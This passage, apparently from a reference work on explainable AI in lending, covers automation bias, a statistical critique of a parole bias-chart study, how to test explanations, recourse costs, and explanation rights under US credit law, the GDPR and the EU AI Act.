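Part of the difficulty is that people rely heavily on advice, even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. In hiring, *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people given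 recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without the recommendations chose equally across groups.

An explanation has to overcome people's strong tendency to accept the model's answer, but a persuasive one may strengthen that tendency. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the danger that a convincing explanation of wrong advice can make people trust that advice more.

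### A parole study with smaller gaps

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They tried a different kind of explanation, a chart showing the model's overall bias against an ethnic group and how much each input contributed to it. They recruited 48 Americans, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women, to grant or deny parole to people in profiles based on the COMPAS data. The researchers gave every group in the profiles the same mix of criminal histories and the same rate of reoffending, so participants had no statistical reason to treat the groups differently.

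Every participant worked with no help, with a recommendation, and with both a recommendation and a bias chart, in varying order. The simulated recommendations were right exactly half the time for every group. The simulated charts, which came from a random number generator, showed high bias in half the cases and low bias in the other half.

For each participant, the researchers calculated the absolute gap in accuracy between men and women and between Black and white candidates, then averaged these gaps over the 48 participants. The last row of the table is this reference's own calculation, not the paper's.

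| | No help | Recommendation | Recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions by each participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average accuracy gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Average accuracy gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Average gap from chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues concluded that the charts made decisions fairer. But the number of decisions also rose from one condition to the next, and chance produces larger absolute gaps in smaller samples, as in the audits described earlier. A participant who makes eight decisions judges four Black and four white candidates, so getting three right in one group and two in the other produces a gap of 25 points. The last row of the table assumes that every participant had a 60% chance of being right about every candidate,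 regardless of race or sex.

The measured gaps are all slightly smaller than the ones in that row. This is expected because the calculation treats every case as equally hard, and some variation disappears when easy and hard cases are spread evenly across groups. The balanced recommendations also reduce the gaps, since a participant who followed every recommendation would have been right about exactly half of each group and had no gap.

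The same explanation also fits the gaps in false positive rates. Each participant made eight decisions and saw only two people of each race who would not reoffend. If participants denied parole to 40% of such people in every group, chance would produce average gaps of about 36, 27 and 19 points. The actual gaps were 29 to 40 points with no help, 20 to 23 with recommendations and 13 to 17 with charts.

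The gap between men and women fell as much as the gap between Black and white candidates, even though the charts showed only ethnic bias and nobody told participants that the model might be biased by sex. Daish and colleagues leave open why the charts worked, but this pattern fits an effect of the number of decisions, which would shrink both gaps alike.

They considered this problem and report that a simulation they ran before the study found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the calculation above, in which the number of decisions alone halves the average gap. Varying the order of the conditions doesn't solve the problem either, because the condition with charts had 32 decisions wherever it came in the order.

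The paper also reports that the charts made participants more accurate when they denied parole. The share of denied candidates who had reoffended rose from 45% with no help to 63% with charts, while overall accuracy stayed at 60%. The 45% is hard to reconcile with the 60% accuracy. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so any participant who denied parole to someone and was right more than half the time overall must also have been right about more than half of their denials. The 45% may be so low because the average counted participants who denied nobody as 0%. Denying nobody would happen most often when participants made only eight decisions.

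Bias charts may still work, and Daish and colleagues could check this with the data they already have. The 32 decisions with charts contain four balanced sets of eight, and the 16 with recommendations contain two. If the charts reduced bias, the average gap within those sets should still be clearly below the gap of about 25 points that participants showed with no help. If it is about the same, the apparent improvement came from the number of decisions.

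A new experiment could settle the question by giving each participant 32 decisions in every condition. Chance would then add the same 14 points to each average, and with 48 participants the researchers could measure a difference between conditions to within about four points. They would also need a model whose advice is better than a coin toss and whose bias is real, because participants can't use a chart made from random numbers to identify which recommendations to distrust.

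### What to test before deployment

Before a lender shows explanations to its loan officers, it should test how they affect error rates in each group. It can take past cases with known outcomes and randomly assign them to officers who see only the prediction or to officers who also see its explanation. Both versions need the same number of cases from each group, and the same mix of good borrowers and defaulters. The model should also be wrong about as often as in real use, because officers who see errors in almost half the cases, as Schoeffer's participants did, may become unusually suspicious.

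The lender should report each group's error rates as well as the gap between them. In this invented example, two kinds of explanation narrow the gap in false positive rates by the same amount.

| Good borrowers refused | Prediction only | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| Group B | 7% | 7% | 11% |
| Gap | 13 points | 9 points | 9 points |

The first explanation helps good borrowers in group A, while the second only harms good borrowers in group B. The lender also needs to check how many defaulters the officers approve, since officers could help good borrowers in group A just by approving more people in that group. For the same reason, it should count separately how often officers override the model when it is right and when it is wrong. The lender can also ask officers how fair they think the model is, but their answers can't replace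 these counts.

A third version of the test could use false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small exercise in which researchers shuffled the contributions among the inputs and showed the results to doctors without telling them about the shuffling. If shuffled explanations change loan officers' decisions as much as real ones do, the officers are reacting to the presence of an explanation and not to its content. The lender should run this test only on past cases, where a misleading explanation can't cause anyone to be refused a loan.

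The test has to be large. If officers refuse around 40% of good borrowers, the lender needs about 1,500 decisions on good borrowers from each group in each version to estimate an explanation's effect on the gap to within five percentage points. With two groups and two versions, that is around 6,000 decisions, or 100 each from 60 officers, plus the decisions on defaulters. The lender would need somewhat more because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other. It doesn't need 6,000 borrowers, since different officers can judge the same cases. But it will learn very little about whether the explanations made lending fairer from a pilot with a few dozen decisions per group.

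## Giving reasons to the people affected

Ana plays no part in these tests and sees only the refusal and whatever reasons the lender gives for it. Suppose the lender tells her that two missed payments counted against her. If one of them belongs to somebody with a similar name, she can have the record corrected, and her score falls to 19%, below the cutoff. If she missed them because her bank had frozen her account by mistake, she can contest the decision and ask an officer to disregard them. If the record is right and she has no excuse, she can learn what to change before she applies again.

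A rejected loan applicant needs to know which facts the lender used, and what values it had for them, so that she can correct any errors in her record. If she wants to contest the decision, she needs access to someone with the power to reverse it. She also needs to know how large a change would be enough for approval if she plans to apply again.

### What one person's reasons can't show

Ana may also suspect that the lender is harder on her group. The lender's reasons for its decision about her can't show whether she is right, even if they are complete and true. In the earlier postcode example, the lender refused 80 of 100 good borrowers in group A and 20 of 100 in group B because they lived in the north of the city. All 100 could get the same accurate letter giving their postcode as the reason.

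If those 100 people compared letters, they would notice that 80 of them were in group A. But that would also happen if the lender refused both groups at the same rate and 80% of its applicants came from group A. To compare refusal rates, they would need to know how many people in each group applied, and to calculate false positive rates they would also need to know who would have repaid. A lender or regulator can pool some of this information, but an applicant can't. American mortgage lenders report applicants' race and the result of each application to the government, which lets outsiders compare refusal rates. But those reports don't show who later defaulted.

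Reasons can also be equally accurate for two groups but less useful to one of them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* uses the term "epistemic fairness" for the equal ability of all groups to understand and act on explanations, and finds that no existing metric measures it. Researchers have made more progress on the narrower question of how much a refused person would have to do to get a different decision.

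### Recourse and its cost

The change in a counterfactual explanation may be impossible, such as being ten years younger. Recourse is the smallest feasible change that reverses the decision:

cost of recourse = lowest cost of any change the person could make that leads the model to approve her

To compare groups, an auditor averages how far the refused people in each group are from approval. If a lender approves applicants at a credit score of 600, and refused applicants average 580 in one group and 540 in the other, those in the second group need to gain three times as many points on average (60 instead of 20).

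A model can pass the usual fairness tests even when refused people in one group are further from approval than those in another. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which income alone decides who gets a credit card and the model predicts perfectly. Suppose the average income in both groups equals the cutoff, but the standard deviation is £5,000 in one group and £10,000 in the other. The model refuses half of each group and makes no mistakes, so it satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds. But to be approved, refused people need on average about £4,000 more income in the first group and £8,000 more in the second.

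The average can also mislead because it covers only people who are still refused. Suppose half of the refused applicants in the 540 group score 590 and the other half score 490. The lender then finds a mistake in its records that had lowered the higher scores by ten points, and approves those applicants. The average shortfall among the rest rises from 60 points to 110, although nobody is worse off. An auditor should therefore report the share refused next to the cost of recourse.

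### Why equal distance can mean unequal effort

Distance to the cutoff is easy to calculate, but the calculation assumes that a person can change each input while the others stay the same. A pay rise usually increases savings too. Suppose refused applicants in both groups are 20 points short, and the lender adds four points for each extra £1,000 of income and four for each extra £1,000 of savings. People in group A save £250 of a £1,000 rise, so it adds five points and they need a £4,000 rise to reach the cutoff. People in group B spend the whole rise supporting relatives, so it adds four points and they need a £5,000 rise.

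The rise may also be harder for one group to get. Von Kügelgen and colleagues mention groups that law or custom keeps out of certain jobs. They therefore measure the effort recourse takes with a causal model of how one change leads to others. They also ask whether the same person would have needed as much effort if she had belonged to a different group.

In simulations, the researchers tested a model trained to equalise the two groups' average distance from the cutoff. On one dataset, the model cut the gap in distance from 0.96 to 0.04, but the gap in cost fell only from 0.40 to 0.28. On another, both gaps fell by about three-quarters. Accuracy dropped by around 20 percentage points on both datasets. Each figure comes from only 50 refused people per group, so small differences mean little, but across all the simulations the researchers found no clear relationship between the measures.

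If a model uses only inputs that group membership doesn't affect, the effort a person needs to change its decision doesn't depend on her group. This restriction cut accuracy on the first dataset from 86.5% to 65.5%, because most useful inputs depend on group membership in some way.

They also tried their method on American census data, with a model that predicted who had a high income. For one person, they estimated how his file would change with his nationality, and with it the easiest way to get a high-income prediction. As a young American man, he would need a professional degree and a private-sector job, which scored 6.2 on their scale of difficulty. As a young foreign man, he would need to be self-employed and work 92 hours a week, which scored 64.2. The exact figures depend on a causal model that the researchers had to assume. But a 92-hour week is not reasonable advice, so "feasible"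 needs a stricter definition than the one the software used.

If the costs differ because of conditions outside the model, changing the model may be the wrong remedy. The researchers suggest subsidies or tax breaks for the group with higher costs instead.

### Advice that expires

Recourse calculations also assume that the model will stay the same, but lenders retrain their models regularly. Suppose Ana follows the lender's advice and raises her income by £3,000, to £30,000. Under the old model she would score 20% and get the loan. The lender has since retrained the model, and each missed payment above the average now adds five points instead of four. Her score is 21.5%, and the lender refuses her again.

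The lender could promise to honour its advice for a year. That would be cheap in Ana's case, since at 21.5% the expected loss is less than a tenth of the profit on one repaid loan. It could also build in a margin and advise her to earn £5,000 more, which would have been enough under both models. But then the model's instability forces applicants to do more than the old model required. If group B has few records and its scores move more with each retraining, its members will need larger margins.

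### American adverse action notices

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires an American lender that refuses credit to give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. This duty is in the Act itself, so it doesn't depend on the disparate-impact rules that the CFPB removed in 2026. Under Regulation B, the lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant, and it can't just write that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary advises against listing more than four reasons. It lets the lender write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, so a notice can be lawful without telling the applicant what to change or by how much.

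Under the commentary, a lender can pick the main reasons in different ways, such as comparing the applicant with all applicants or with those who only just qualified. Suppose people who only just qualify at Ana's lender have, on average, an income of £28,000, one missed payment and seven years of credit history. These values give a score of 20%.

| Input | Ana compared with all applicants | Ana compared with people who only just qualified |
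|---|---|---|
| Income | +8 points | +1 point |
| Missed payments | +6 points | +4 points |
| Years of credit history | −3 points | −2 points |

The notice would list income at the top under the first method and missed payments at the top under the second. Both notices would be accurate, but the second would be more useful to someone who wants to know how she differed from the people who got loans.

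If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles the applicant to the credit score the lender used and the key factors that lowered it. She can also get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors in it, so this is the most useful of the American rules for correcting wrong data. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022) note in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* that such duties led credit bureaus, including Experian and Equifax, to develop models that produce clearer reasons.

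### European data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but she can then usually demand human intervention, state her case and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

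Two rulings of the EU Court of Justice have strengthened these rights. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court ruled that a German credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the bank "draws strongly" on that score. The agency had argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision to refuse the loan. If the Court had agreed, an applicant might have got an explanation from neither company, because the bank didn't know how the agency calculated the score.

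In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator refused somebody a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that a company could explain the extent to which different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

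A lender may still fall outside Article 22 if its officers make real decisions and treat the score as one factor among several. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, but they were still under negotiation when the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### Article 86 of the AI Act

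The EU's AI Act covers some of the decisions that Article 22 misses. Its Article 86 applies when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects somebody, even if a person makes the final choice. Annex III lists these systems, which include those for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. The person affected can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 171*, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

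The EU AI Act doesn't specify what an explanation under Article 86 must contain. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) observes that the Act generally imposes obligations without concrete technical requirements. A lender therefore can't be sure whether a list of SHAP contributions would be enough.

The timetable is also confusing because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems but did not change the Act's general starting date, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms.

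| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | The Act in general, including Article 86 |
| December 2, 2027 | The main duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
| August 2, 2028 | The same duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

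artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page gives August 2, 2026, as the date for the right to an explanation. But the postponed part of the Act includes the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system to explain, while an applicant could reply that the system is already on the list in Annex III.

The lender's second argument looks stronger. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new wording of Article 111. If a high-risk system is already in use before the postponed duties begin in December 2027, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. That condition applies to every credit model now in use. A private lender that only retrains its model on new data could argue that the design hasn't changed, and so might avoid Article 86 for years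 after that date.

An applicant may not know that an automated system was involved in the decision about her. Hummel and colleagues list a duty to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, but the EU has postponed this and other duties to December 2027. Until the courts clarify Article 86, European applicants will have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

### Uncertainty and group error rates

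None of these laws expressly requires an organisation to tell the person affected how uncertain the prediction was, or how often the model is wrong about people in her group.

| Law | What the person can get | Uncertainty of the prediction | Error rates by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Main reasons, and any credit score used | No | No |
| GDPR | The logic behind an automated decision, and a way to contest it | No | No |
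| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | No |

Ana could therefore receive a lawful explanation without learning that five versions of the model scored her from 8% to 41%, or that the lender wrongly refuses people in her group three times as often as it does others. The first fact would help her contest the decision, and the second would give her a reason to complain to a regulator.

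The AI Act does more for organisations than for applicants. Article 13 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to tell their customers how accurate the systems are and, "when appropriate", how well they perform for specific groups. This duty also starts in December 2027 for credit scoring. The European Union has also given equality bodies a way to obtain documents about a system through the national authorities that supervise it, and has let companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, in more circumstances to detect and correct bias, though only when strictly necessary. Under these rules, organisations could gather the pooled evidence that a single applicant lacks.

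### Whether mandatory explanations can harm people

Mohammadi and colleagues argue that requiring full explanations can leave both companies and consumers worse off. In their economic model, two companies each choose their product's quality, price and level of explanation, and customers differ in how much they value quality and explanations. When companies can choose whether to explain, they can attract different customers and avoid a price war. Requiring full explanations removes one way for them to differ, and the products on offer may then suit consumers less well.

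The result is mathematically possible, but there is no data on how often it happens, and the researchers also find that mandates often benefit society. Their model treats an explanation as a feature that customers value when they buy a product. But Ana wants an explanation because the lender turned her down. It would benefit her by helping her correct a wrong record or overturn a bad decision, and competition gives a lender little reason to help people it has rejected.

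The danger that explanations will mislead people is more serious. A simplified explanation may match the model less well for one group than for others. Advice may no longer apply by the time an applicant has paid for a course or changed jobs to follow it. An accurate letter about an applicant's missed payments may also convince her that the lender treats her group fairly, although the letter contains no evidence about that. Mohammadi and colleagues cite Peter Norvig, a former research director at Google, who points out that people also explain their own decisions badly and thinks that watching a system's outputs over time is a better way to judge it.

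Norvig's argument supports publishing error rates, but it is a poor reason to withhold individual explanations. Ana can't learn from error rates that somebody else's missed payment is on her file. Lenders can make explanations safer by keeping the facts they used separate from any advice, and by stating how long the advice will hold. They can also track the people who follow the advice, and check whether they approve those who reapply at the same rate in each group.
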